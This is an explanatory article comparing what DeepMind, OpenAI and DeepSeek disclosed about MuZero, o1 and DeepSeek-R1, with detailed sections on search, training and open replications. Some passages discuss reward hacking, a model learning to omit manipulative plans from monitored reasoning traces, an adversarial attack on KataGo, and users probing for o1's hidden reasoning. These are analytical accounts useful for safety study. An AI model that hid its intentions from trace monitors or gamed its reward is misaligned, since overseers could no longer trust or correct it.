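# How AI labs have disclosed or withheld advances in search and reasoning, from MuZero to o1 and DeepSeek-R1

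## What can a lab disclose about a system that searches or reasons?

A computer program can often give a better answer to a hard problem by doing more work first. Game-playing programs do this by search, looking ahead through possible moves. Since 2024, language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have done something similar by reasoning, which means writing out a long line of working before answering. Labs have disclosed very different amounts about these systems. DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, described its game-playing program MuZero in a detailed paper in 2019. When OpenAI launched its model o1 in September 2024, it reported impressive scores but disclosed very little about the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the trained model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, with an account of how its researchers had made it.

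### The basic ideas

All three systems learned through reinforcement learning. The system tries something and receives a score (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts it towards whatever scored well. Meyer (2025), in *Reliable ‘reasoning’ AI agents may be just around the corner*, describes the loop for a general reader as posing a problem, signalling whether the answer was right, and repeating until the model is very good at the task. In chess, the reward can be the result of the game. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one, and in programming, it can run the model's code against a set of tests. A reward that comes from a fixed check like these is called a verifiable reward.

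Tree search is a way of planning. A chess player has a few dozen legal moves, each with a few dozen replies, so a program can't follow every line to the end and has to sample. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes the version that MuZero uses. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. A neural network estimates how good that position is, and the program uses the estimate to update the average score of every move that led there. In Go, MuZero ran 800 simulations before each move, then chose a move based on how often the simulations had visited each one. Unlike its predecessor AlphaZero, which planned using the rules of the game, MuZero planned with a model it had learned.

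A reasoning model is a language model trained, mainly by reinforcement learning, to write out a long line of reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that DeepSeek published with its model, reproduces part of a trace from an intermediate version of R1-Zero, R1's forerunner. Partway through an equation with nested square roots, the model stops, flags an "aha moment" and goes back to the first line. It backtracks in the text, without a search tree. DeepSeek's researchers had not prescribed this backtracking; they rewarded correct answers and a set format.

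The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and modify it. R1's weights are free to download, but there are 671 billion of them, so the model is expensive to run. Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, a project to rebuild the parts of R1 that DeepSeek did not release, needed sixteen Nvidia H100 processors to hold the model and used thirty-two to generate text at a useful rate.

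Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 samples that it had curated with R1's help. One student, with 7 billion parameters, solved 55.5% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o, the general-purpose OpenAI model that DeepSeek used for comparison, solved 9.3%.

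### What there is to disclose

A lab with a working system could disclose about ten separate things. A competitor would use each one differently from an outside researcher who wants to know whether the system is safe.

The least a lab can disclose is how well the system performs. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, reported that the model solved 74% of AIME problems with a single attempt at each, compared with roughly 10% for GPT-4o. A competitor learns from this that money spent on reasoning need not be wasted, and a safety researcher learns what kind of model to prepare for.

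A lab discloses more when it shows how performance changes with compute. OpenAI published two charts in which o1's accuracy rises with the compute used in training and with the compute used to think about each problem. The compute axes are logarithmic, so each further gain requires multiplying the compute. Schrittwieser and colleagues also showed how far extra search helped MuZero. In Go, it matched a program that had the true rules even at ten seconds of search per move, about a hundred times longer than in training, while on Atari video games the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. A competitor can use such curves to decide where to put its resources, and a safety researcher can use them to estimate what a model might do with more compute than its testers gave it.

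Competitors can use a disclosed algorithm to build a similar system. Its main value to safety researchers is in showing what the training rewarded, which matters a great deal if they hope to catch bad behaviour by reading the model's reasoning traces. OpenAI argued that such monitoring works only if developers do not train the chain of thought to comply with policies or please users. DeepSeek's last training stage scored R1's entire response for harmlessness, including the reasoning. Anyone who finds nothing alarming in R1's traces should take this into account, which is possible only because DeepSeek disclosed it.

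Labs report failed attempts less often, though these reports can save a rival months of work. *DeepSeek-R1* describes two failures, one with reward models that grade each step of the reasoning and one with a tree search over pieces of the answer, similar to the search in AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program. It adds that neither failure proves the approach can't work. Such reports also give safety researchers evidence about how training goes wrong. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models when training R1-Zero because they are prone to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to score highly without doing the task well.

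If a lab discloses its settings and compute, other groups can estimate what it would cost to reproduce the system. For each board game, DeepMind used 16 of Google's TPU chips to train MuZero and 1,000 more to generate games. A competitor can use these figures to budget for its own version, and a safety researcher can use them to work out how many other organisations could afford one.

Training data is often the hardest ingredient to replace, so a published dataset spares a competitor the work of building one. It also lets a safety researcher check whether test questions leaked into training, or whether the developer trained on another company's outputs. Data disclosure raises little difficulty for MuZero, which produced its own data by playing. Language models depend on text and problems from elsewhere, and developers say little about that material. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency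 Report* scores the company's disclosures item by item, drawing on documents later than the January 2025 paper. It gives DeepSeek zero on each of the first ten items, which cover how the company acquired its data, from whom, and on what terms people worked on it. DeepSeek does earn points for explaining where its synthetic data came from and why the company made it.

When a lab releases its code, competitors don't have to write and debug their own, and safety researchers can repeat a training run with one thing changed. Pseudocode, which lays out a program's logic but isn't ready to run, gives some of the same help.

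A competitor with the weights can run, adapt and sell a model without understanding how its makers trained it. A researcher with the weights can test the model without asking permission, examine its internals, and check the developer's claims. Two weeks after R1's release, Hugging Face had rerun a standard mathematics benchmark on all six distilled models and come within 3.3 percentage points of DeepSeek's reported score for each.

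A competitor can train a student model on reasoning traces. The traces are also the closest thing safety researchers have to a record of how the model reached its answer, though that record may not be faithful. OpenAI shows o1's users a model-written summary of the reasoning. DeepSeek's API returns R1's chain of thought, according to the English version of the press release in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*.

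A lab can also disclose its safety tests, the last kind of disclosure considered here. These help a competitor least, though they set a standard that customers may expect it to meet. Outside researchers can see what the developer looked for and what it found, then repeat the tests or test for something else. For example, OpenAI reported that o1-preview, the early version of o1 that it released first, gave safe answers to 93.4% of a set of difficult harmful prompts, up from 71.4% for GPT-4o.

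### Three systems compared

The table compares the three systems on these items. The o1 column covers the September 2024 announcement, and the R1 column covers what DeepSeek had released by the end of January 2025.

| Item | MuZero | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Performance as compute grows | Yes, for training and for search | Curves, but no amounts of compute | Accuracy over training steps, but no amounts of compute |
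| Algorithm | Yes, with equations | Only that it is large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought | Yes, with equations |
| Failed attempts | Comparisons with weaker variants | No | Two, with reasons |
| Settings and compute | Both | No | Some settings; no compute figure for the reinforcement learning |
| Training data | Made by self-play; procedure described | No | Described in outline, not released |
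| Code | Pseudocode | No | Some, under the MIT licence; no training pipeline |
| Weights | No | No | Yes, with six distilled models |
| Reasoning traces | Does not apply | A few samples; otherwise summaries | Yes, in full |
| Safety tests | None reported | Yes, with a separate system card | Harmlessness training described; no test results |

No column is all yes or all no, so calling a system "open" or "closed" leaves out most of the detail. DeepMind explained MuZero thoroughly enough for outsiders to try to reproduce it, but did not release a trained version for the public to test. OpenAI explained almost nothing about o1's training, but ChatGPT users could test o1-preview with their own questions on launch day.

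R1 is the hardest to label. DeepSeek (2025) called it a "fully open-source model" in its release note. A contributor to *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, disagreed because they could not find the code that processed the data and ran the training, which the Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Meyer writes that DeepSeek outlined its recipe but did not release "the recipe itself", by which he means something another team could execute. DeepSeek did publish a recipe in the more usual sense, a description of how developers trained the model, though it has gaps. R1 is best described as an open-weight model with a published recipe and private data. Some assessors have stopped using a single label. The OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1* entry, for example, has separate lines for the scientific paper, the model card, the datasheet,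 the software package, the interface and the licences.

### Learning that it works and learning how

Competitors can learn from a result or a scaling curve that a method works, and from the algorithm, settings, data and code how it works. Weights and traces pass on the capability itself. A company can train a student model on a teacher model's traces without ever finding out how the teacher model learned to produce them.

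In practice, the line between disclosing that a method works and disclosing how it works is blurry. OpenAI withheld o1's training method but credited the gains to reinforcement learning acting on the chain of thought, which ruled out many approaches and left several open. The R1 paper credits the o1 series with being the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought. It then lists what other researchers had tried, including step-by-step reward models, reinforcement learning and tree search, and notes that none of it had matched o1's general performance. DeepSeek tried step-by-step rewards and tree search too, then dropped them. The paper places those failures in the early stages of developing R1 but gives no dates, so we can't tell from it whether a fuller disclosure from OpenAI would have prevented them.

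Judging how a disclosure affected competition between labs requires two quantities. The first is the lag, the time between one lab's public demonstration and another group's equal result on the same test. The lag depends on which model version and which test are compared. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, above the 74.4% in OpenAI's announcement, but DeepSeek compared R1 with a newer o1, dated 17 December, which scored 79.2%. Measured from that version, the lag is 34 days. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5% against the newer o1's 75.7%, so DeepSeek had not caught up on that test. DeepSeek took the newer o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because access to the model from mainland China was difficult.

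The other quantity is how much of the lag the disclosure explains, and the evidence for this is always indirect. Nobody can observe how long DeepSeek would have taken if OpenAI had kept silent about o1, or how much sooner it would have finished with the full method. One can only look at what the follower already had, what it says it used, and what else it may have had access to. DeepSeek took its reinforcement-learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, from its own earlier work, so o1's launch does not account for that part. Meyer reports that OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek used o1's outputs in breach of OpenAI's terms. If that is true, some of DeepSeek's speed came from access to the product and had little to do with what OpenAI chose to publish.

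The link is much easier to establish when the follower names its source. Within about two weeks of R1's release, Hugging Face had added DeepSeek's algorithm to a public training library under the name DeepSeek gave it.

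## What did DeepMind publish about AlphaZero and MuZero, and who built on it?

DeepMind announced its self-taught game programs in scientific papers, which were most of what it released. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself without using human games, appeared in *Nature* in October 2017. The AlphaZero preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, followed in December 2017 and applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. In matches of 100 games each, AlphaZero never lost to Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, and beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, 60 games to 40. *Science* published the full AlphaZero paper in 2018. The MuZero preprint came out in November 2019 and the *Nature* version in December 2020.

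DeepMind did not release the trained networks or the training code. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), which describes a Facebook team's effort to rebuild AlphaZero, reports that the published papers also left out details. The AlphaZero paper did not specify how many recent games the training should draw on. Neither it nor the AlphaGo Zero paper gave the constant that balances exploring new moves against repeating good ones. The AlphaGo Zero paper also omitted the number of machines that had generated the games, so outsiders could not work out how much computation the training used. The MuZero preprint (Schrittwieser and colleagues) was more complete. It gave the number of stored games (the most recent million), the exploration constants and the chip counts, and included pseudocode and the data behind its charts.

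### How MuZero works

MuZero consists of three functions, all of them neural networks. The representation function $h$ takes recent observations, such as the last eight positions on a Go board or the last 32 frames of an Atari game, and turns them into a block of numbers called a hidden state. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and estimates two things: which moves look promising (the policy) and how well the game is likely to go from there (the value). With $\theta$ for the weights, $o$ for observations and $a$ for moves:

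$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$$

Nothing in the training requires a hidden state to resemble the board. It only has to support good predictions of reward, policy and value.

During its search, AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and detect the end of the game. MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the game's current position. Deeper in the tree it relies on what it has learned, and it rarely considers illegal moves because none occurred in its training games. Its search can continue past the end of a game, where the network should keep predicting the same result.

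In each simulation, MuZero works its way down the tree by picking the move with the highest score at every step:

$$\text{score}_a = Q_a + C\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1+N_a}, \qquad C = 1.25+\log\frac{N_{\text{all}}+19{,}653}{19{,}652}$$

$Q_a$ is the average value that earlier simulations found after move $a$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. $P_a$ is the probability that the policy gave the move before the search. $N_a$ is the number of visits to that move, and $N_{\text{all}}$ is the number of visits to all moves from the same position. In *MuZero Intuition*, an explanation for general readers, the preprint's first author, Schrittwieser (2020), points out that the logarithm is close to zero when there are few visits. $C$ is then about 1.25.

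As an invented example, suppose the search has made 16 visits to three possible moves. The square root of 16 is 4, so the scores are as follows.

| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 0.60 | 1.25 × 0.5 × 4/11 = 0.23 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.55 | 1.25 × 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.25 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.25 × 0.2 × 4/2 = 0.50 | 0.90 |

MuZero explores C next. C has the worst average and the lowest prior, but the search has tried it only once, so its bonus is large. If the new position beneath C is worth 0.20, C's average drops to 0.30 and its visit count rises to 2, which lowers its score to about 0.64 (assuming the rescaling stays the same). A then has the highest score and gets the next simulation. After hundreds of simulations, most of the visits have gone to the moves that still looked good when searched further.

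Those visit counts are also the lesson the network learns from. Training takes a stored game, starts at some point in it, and runs the model forward $K=5$ steps along the moves that were really played. It then adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

$$\text{loss}=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\left(L^{k}_{\text{reward}}+L^{k}_{\text{value}}+L^{k}_{\text{policy}}\right)+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The reward term compares the predicted reward with the actual reward. DeepMind dropped this term for board games, which have no rewards before the end. The value term compares the predicted value with a target. In board games the target is the final result, and in Atari it is ten steps of real rewards plus the search's estimate of what comes after. The policy term compares the policy the network predicts before searching with the share of search visits each move received. The last term discourages large weights.

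One reader of *MuZero Intuition* asked what the network could learn from the policy term, since it produces both sides of the comparison. Schrittwieser replied that the search combines many value estimates, so its policy is better than the network's first guess. The network is trained towards this policy, which improves the next search.

### What a reader could rebuild

A competent programmer could write all of this from the preprint. The preprint gives the equations, the number and width of the network layers, the batch size and the move encoding, and it refers readers to the pseudocode for any settings missing from the text. The programmer would still have to write the software to generate games and learn from them on hundreds of chips, and then train the network from scratch.

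In the comments under Schrittwieser's post, an amateur building MuZero for Go was stuck on the size of the hidden state. Schrittwieser told him that DeepMind used 256 planes, as the methods section says, and suggested 64 or 128 for a home project. The amateur had already switched to a 9×9 board because he couldn't train on the full 19×19 board at home.

### Rebuilding AlphaZero

The first open attempt to replicate AlphaGo Zero had begun within weeks of the *Nature* paper. In *Zero performance*, a thread on the Computer-go mailing list, one contributor estimated that a replication would take him about 1,700 years, based on DeepMind's 29 million games at roughly 200 moves each. That works out at around nine seconds of computing per move. He proposed sharing the work over the internet and guessed that ten people would join, or 80 with a lot of luck. On 24 October 2017, Isla (2017) passed the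 idea on to a Go forum in *Leela-zero project*, with a link to the code. The program already existed, but it needed a trained network, which the volunteers were to supply.

The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto and many contributors built Leela Zero. By late April 2018 it was the strongest publicly available Go program, according to Tian and Zitnick (2018) in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*. Their own program, ELF OpenGo, then beat it by 198 games to 2. They first claimed 200 to 0, but corrected this a day later after discovering that Leela Zero had been playing with less time than they intended. Facebook had started the project earlier that year and released the code and a trained model on 2 May 2018.

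ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the version that won these games, because they had changed the code while it was training. They therefore trained another model from scratch on 2,000 GPUs and documented it. The new model reached superhuman strength in nine days, and its final version rated about 150 Elo points above the prototype (on the Elo scale, also used in chess, a 150-point lead means winning roughly 70% of games). Facebook released this model too, along with 20 million self-play games. Facebook's *FAIR open-sources new ELF OpenGo data set, research, and insights* (2019) announced an analysis of 87,000 professional games alongside the models.

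Two days after Facebook first released the weights, Pascutto reported in a thread started by Althöfer (2018), *Message by Facebook AI group*, that he and others had converted the network to Leela Zero's format. Leela Zero later trained partly on games from Facebook's networks, and Wu (2019) judges in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper on KataGo, that this probably helped it learn faster.

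David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, never used more than 28 GPUs at a time in KataGo's main run. After 19 days it was stronger than ELF OpenGo, winning 239 of 400 games when both programs did the same amount of search. Wu found several inefficiencies in the way AlphaZero learned. One arises because each game yields only one result, a win or a loss, from which the network must learn to judge positions. Shorter searches allow more games and so more results, but the policy learns best from long searches. Wu had KataGo search quickly on three-quarters of its moves and thoroughly on the rest, and trained it only on the moves it had searched thoroughly.

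Wu also had the network predict who would own each point on the board at the end of the game, and the winning margin. If the network loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership prediction has a large error in that corner, which locates the mistake more directly than the result alone. When Wu removed each improvement in turn, training took between 1.25 and 1.65 times as long. Multiplying these gains gives a speedup of about ninefold, with a factor of 3.6 from techniques that don't depend on Go and 2.6 from Go-specific ones.

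Wu estimated that KataGo was about 50 times as efficient as ELF OpenGo and, conservatively, at least ten times as efficient as Leela Zero. He called the measure crude. He thought his tests understated the gains because they lasted only two days, and that differences in infrastructure and implementation probably explained some of the remaining gap. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes KataGo as its closest practical precedent but warns that chess may reward a different split between playing more games and searching more positions.

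Tencent released another copy, PhoenixGo, with a trained network, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), and Tian and colleagues list several proprietary programs, including FineArt and Golaxy. Outside researchers found KataGo the most useful. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports an attack that exposed a weakness in KataGo, which the researchers chose because it was the strongest publicly available Go system. They could not have run the same tests on AlphaZero's own network, so this safety research depended on DeepMind publishing the method and on someone else publishing the weights.

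### What others did with MuZero

Programmers had posted at least two open versions of MuZero by the end of 2019, including muzero-general. Ye, Liu and colleagues write in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) that these versions could handle only simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and that scaling up to video games took real engineering work.

Ye and colleagues, based mainly at Tsinghua University and UC Berkeley, did that work and also improved the algorithm. Their program, EfficientZero, played each of 26 Atari games for the equivalent of two hours, a test known as Atari 100k. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, it scored a mean of 194.3% and a median of 109.0%. (These figures appear in the paper's abstract and results table, but the running text gives 190.4% and 116.0%.) Their version of plain MuZero, with the same settings and the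 same two hours, scored a mean of 56.2% and a median of 22.7%.

EfficientZero makes three changes to MuZero. First, to learn more from each move, it compares the hidden state that the dynamics function predicted with the one that the representation function computes from the next real frame, and trains the two to match. Second, it predicts the total reward over several steps, because the exact timing of a reward can be hard to predict. In Pong, for example, it is easy to see that a player is going to miss the ball but hard to say on exactly which frame the point will be lost. Third, when it learns from old games, which an earlier and weaker version of the program played, it uses fewer of the real rewards and runs a fresh search to estimate the rest. The first change mattered most. Without it, the mean score fell to 88.1%, while dropping either of the others left it at about 148%.

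EfficientZero beat the human tester on only 14 of the 26 games, and a few very high scores pull its mean up. It scored 414 in Breakout, where the human scored 30, but 809 in Alien, where the human scored 7,128. It was also far weaker than the original MuZero, which reached a median of 2,041% on the full set of 57 games after training on 20 billion frames per game. EfficientZero used 400,000 frames per game. It learned from far less data than MuZero, as robotics would require, but did not improve on MuZero's peak performance. By 2023 a second program, BBF, had also reached human level overall on Atari 100k, according to *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023). No program had reached human level on every one of the 26 games without far more data.

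Later toolkits made such comparisons easier. *LightZero* (2023) put nine algorithms descended from AlphaZero behind one interface, so that researchers could combine techniques from separate papers. *MiniZero* (2023) compared AlphaZero with MuZero on Go, Othello and Atari. MuZero's creators also kept publishing. The original preprint had left games involving chance for future work, and *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites a follow-up on them co-written by David Silver, one of MuZero's lead authors. It also cites a version of MuZero that controls compression in VP9, Google's video format.

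### Was compute the barrier?

One could read this history as showing that the method behind AlphaZero was widely known but few could afford the hardware to use it. Tian and colleagues come close to saying this when they describe thousands of TPUs as out of reach for most researchers. The table compares DeepMind's hardware with that of the groups that built on its work. The totals for Go come from Wu, and those for Atari are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. Because TPUs and GPUs are different chips, only large differences mean much.

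| System | Hardware | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Go | 5,000 TPUs for self-play, 64 for training | Several days | About 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs for self-play, 8 for training | 13–14 days to the final model | About 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo, 2019 run | At most 28 GPUs | 19 days | About 1.4 GPU-years |
| MuZero, each board game | 1,000 TPUs for self-play, 16 for training | Not given | Unknown |
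| MuZero, each Atari game | 32 TPUs for self-play, 8 for training | 12 hours | 480 TPU-hours |
| EfficientZero, each Atari game | 4 GPUs | 7 hours | 28 GPU-hours |

Ye and colleagues say that MuZero needed 64 TPUs for an Atari game, which doesn't match the 40 in DeepMind's own preprint.

The claim holds up well for the first year or so. Leela Zero had working code in October 2017 and then spent years training, while Facebook, which owned thousands of GPUs, was beating professionals within a few months of starting its project. But compute wasn't Facebook's only advantage. It already had a framework for game research and an earlier Go program, Darkforest, so it had people who knew the subject. Leela Zero was also slow partly because of bugs, which Wu notes slowed learning during the first 10–15% of its run.

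KataGo is the main evidence against the claim. If AlphaZero's computation had been a fixed requirement, a project with 28 GPUs could not have met it. Better ideas reduced the requirement by a factor of about 50, so part of the computation used in 2017 was needed only because more efficient methods were not yet known. Wu took one of these ideas from Darkforest and a detail of his search from Leela Zero, and he measured his progress against the published networks of both Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. EfficientZero also took parts of its search and its use of GPUs from ELF OpenGo. These groups learned what to build from DeepMind's papers, but much of the saving in computation came from code and networks that followers had released to each other.

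Engineering difficulty seems to have limited the use of MuZero about as much as hardware did. Forty TPUs for half a day is a lot for a student but manageable for a company or a well-funded university, and it is a tiny fraction of what AlphaZero needed. Even so, Ye and colleagues could find no high-quality open version two years after the preprint, and they list this, along with the computation required, as an obstacle to wider use.

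Although more efficient methods had reduced the computing needed for training, KataGo's developers later used far more of it to build a stronger program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that KataGo's later networks took more than 15,000 GPU-days. That is about 41 GPU-years, or some 30 times the original run.

### Why publishing cost DeepMind little

DeepMind published a method that had taken years to develop, and within months other companies had programs of similar strength. This doesn't seem to have hurt DeepMind. The usual explanation is that it didn't sell Go programs, and that papers in *Nature* and *Science* brought it prestige and helped it hire researchers. This is plausible, but it is an inference, since neither the MuZero preprint nor *MuZero Intuition* gives a reason for publishing.

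Those two works document a hope that planning with a learned model would be useful outside games, in settings where no perfect simulator exists. They also show that publication mattered to at least one of the people involved. Schrittwieser wrote his explanation to celebrate the *Nature* paper, linked to other people's projects and answered questions from strangers trying to copy his work. This is consistent with the prestige explanation, but equally consistent with him simply enjoying explaining things. Tian and Zitnick, by contrast, stated Facebook's motive, writing that they hoped to inspire new applications and research directions.

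The part of the inference about products is stronger, since a rival with a better Go program took no customers from DeepMind. But it explains the release of a game-playing program better than the release of a general planning method. Video compression is worth money to Google, which owns YouTube, and the VP9 work shows that MuZero could help with it. DeepMind had published the method before that work. It may not have foreseen the use, or it may have judged that a rival would struggle to profit from the paper without the necessary engineers and chips.

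Publication probably also felt safer because training took so much computing power, though this is again a guess. In 2017, by the mailing list's estimate, a reader of the AlphaGo Zero paper with one good graphics card would have needed 1,700 years to repeat the training. With the published weights, that reader could have skipped the training. Whatever DeepMind's reason for withholding them, the protection was brief, because Facebook released a superhuman network less than seven months after the *Nature* paper.

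## What did OpenAI reveal and withhold when it launched o1?

DeepMind announced MuZero with equations and pseudocode. OpenAI's blog post of 12 September 2024, which announced o1, had neither.

### What OpenAI revealed

OpenAI's main claim was that large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning traces works. It wrote that its algorithm taught the model to think productively, and that o1 learned to notice its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when stuck. The company called the process "highly data-efficient" but did not define the term. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that this could mean the training needed few human-labelled examples. It could also mean only that the model improved more per word of text than in pretraining, the earlier stage in which it learned to predict text, and that would be easy to achieve.

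OpenAI published detailed benchmark results. On the 2024 AIME, o1 scored 74% with one attempt at each problem, compared with 12% for GPT-4o (9.3% in the post's appendix). o1's score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, and to 93% when it used a "learned scoring function" to rank 1,000 attempts. Customers couldn't yet use o1, but they could use o1-preview, which scored 44.6%.

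OpenAI also reported that human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin on coding, data analysis and mathematics, but not on some natural-language tasks.

Besides the two charts of accuracy against training compute and thinking time, the post included eight sample traces of o1-preview working through problems such as decoding a cipher, writing a script and calculating the pH of a solution.

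### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI withheld the algorithm, the training data, the amounts of compute, the size of the model and what the model was rewarded for during training. Rivals could see from the charts that accuracy kept rising, but not how much compute the improvement took.

OpenAI also withheld the raw reasoning traces that o1 produced when answering users. ChatGPT showed summaries of them, while developers using the API saw no reasoning.

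### The stated reasons for hiding the traces

OpenAI said it decided to hide o1's raw reasoning from users after weighing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring that reasoning. It explained only the last at any length. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison (2024) took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want other developers training their models on o1's reasoning.

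The argument for monitoring starts from the hope that a trace reveals what a model is doing. If a developer penalises traces that contain a plan to manipulate the user, the model can avoid the penalty equally well by ceasing to manipulate or by continuing and leaving the plan out of the trace. A developer who wants traces to stay informative should therefore not train them to look well behaved. OpenAI made this a condition for monitoring.

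This is a reason not to train on the traces, but it doesn't justify hiding them. OpenAI's staff could read the traces equally well if customers could read them too, and outsiders might catch things the staff had missed. OpenAI briefly stated a separate reason for hiding them, which was that it did not want to show users an "unaligned" chain of thought. That concern would apply even if nobody monitored the traces.

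There is a better argument for hiding the raw traces, though OpenAI did not spell it out. If customers could read the traces, they would complain about the strange or offensive ones, and the company would be tempted to train the model not to produce them. Hiding the traces removes that temptation, but a company could also resist it or put a warning label on the traces. Competitive advantage is a much more direct reason for hiding them, because it prevents rivals from using them as training data.

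In the same post's safety section, OpenAI wrote that "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought" was an effective way to teach the model values. This seems to conflict with training no policy compliance onto the chain of thought. Perhaps OpenAI taught the model to recall its rules and reason about them, without grading the chain of thought for obedience. The o1 system card, which OpenAI (2024) updated in December, describes models reasoning about safety policies in context, which fits this reading. The launch post did not explain which kinds of policy training OpenAI applied to the chain of thought and which it ruled out.

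### Objections at the time

OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the traces had disadvantages and said it tried to make up for them by teaching o1 to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in the answer. Willison, a programmer who builds software on language models, was not satisfied. In notes published on launch day, he wrote that "interpretability and transparency are everything to me" and called the decision a big step backwards. If a complicated prompt produced a bad answer, he could not see where the reasoning had gone wrong.

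OpenAI billed developers for o1's hidden reasoning text as output and suggested allowing about 25,000 tokens for it (a token is a word or a piece of one). Developers could see how many of these tokens they were billed for, but they couldn't judge whether the model had used them well.

Within a week of o1's launch, users who tried to see its raw reasoning reported getting warning emails from OpenAI. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Has Threatened to Ban Users* (2024) attributes the story to Benj Edwards of Ars Technica. According to PC Gamer's *Please halt this activity*, the emails told users to stop and warned that they could lose access to the model if they continued. One user claimed that writing "reasoning trace" in a prompt was enough to trigger the warning. Frank Landymore, writing for Futurism, saw the emails as a sign of how far OpenAI had moved from its early support for open-source AI.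 The coverage relies on Ars Technica's article and users' posts, which are good evidence that OpenAI sent such emails but don't reliably show what triggered them.

In the emails, OpenAI called the product "GPT-4o with Reasoning", which suggests that it built o1 on top of GPT-4o, although a product name in a form letter is weak evidence. The warnings make sense if OpenAI feared copying or embarrassment, but they did not help it monitor the traces.

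### What a rival could work out

In *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter, researchers at Cornell and Hugging Face, tried to reconstruct the method from public clues. They began with the sentence in which OpenAI described its algorithm. From "reinforcement learning" they inferred that the reward came from problems with checkable answers, from "chain of thought" that the model did its extra work at answering time in the text itself, and from "data-efficient" that the set of training problems was limited. They also drew on conversations with experts, published research and rumours, and arrived at four candidate methods.

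| Method | What the model would learn from | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Its own attempts that reached the right answer | Very simple, with good results in earlier work | No evidence that it teaches a model to plan or correct itself; wasteful |
| Process rewards | Attempts guided by a score for each step | Step scores had helped before | Perhaps not enough for planning; writing and scoring would have to merge into one trace |
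| Search, as in AlphaZero | Attempts found by exploring many possible next steps | A major success in games; improves with more search | Complex and costly; OpenAI's comments and rumours pointed elsewhere |
| Learning to correct | Failed attempts joined to successful corrections | Teaches correction directly; needs only one model at answering time | Complicated training; few published results |

The training chart ruled out the idea that o1 was just GPT-4o with a clever prompt, because a prompt doesn't improve with training compute. But it did little to distinguish between the four methods, since a developer could spend more training compute on any of them.

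Nathan Lambert, head of post-training at the research institute AI2, later said the thinking-time chart had misled him. He had taken it to mean that OpenAI could adjust how much compute o1 used for each answer. Searching more branches is the most intuitive way to do that, and he guessed that o1 combined process rewards in training with a shallow search while answering. Late in 2024 he argued the opposite in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*. He wrote that OpenAI could have drawn the same chart without any search by collecting many answers to each problem, grouping them by length and plotting the accuracy of each group.

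Suppose a model answers one problem 100 times. Fifty answers are about 2,000 tokens long, and 20 of these are right. The other fifty are about 8,000 tokens long, and 35 are right. The chart would then show accuracy rising from 40% to 70% as thinking time grows, even though nobody controlled how long the model thought.

OpenAI wrote in its post that it evaluated o1 on "the maximal test-time compute setting" unless it stated otherwise. This suggests that there was some control over test-time compute. The setting could have been a search budget or a limit on length.

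The sample traces revealed more. In the cipher problem, o1-preview writes "Hmm", tries matching letters to letters, and then begins line after line with "Alternatively" as it drops one idea for another. In the chemistry problem, it writes "Wait" and replaces a formula. These dead ends suggest that o1 wrote a single continuous text when it answered, because a program that explored many branches and printed the best one would normally have cut them. A commenter on Lambert's article took the same view at launch, partly because OpenAI called o1 a model and not a system.

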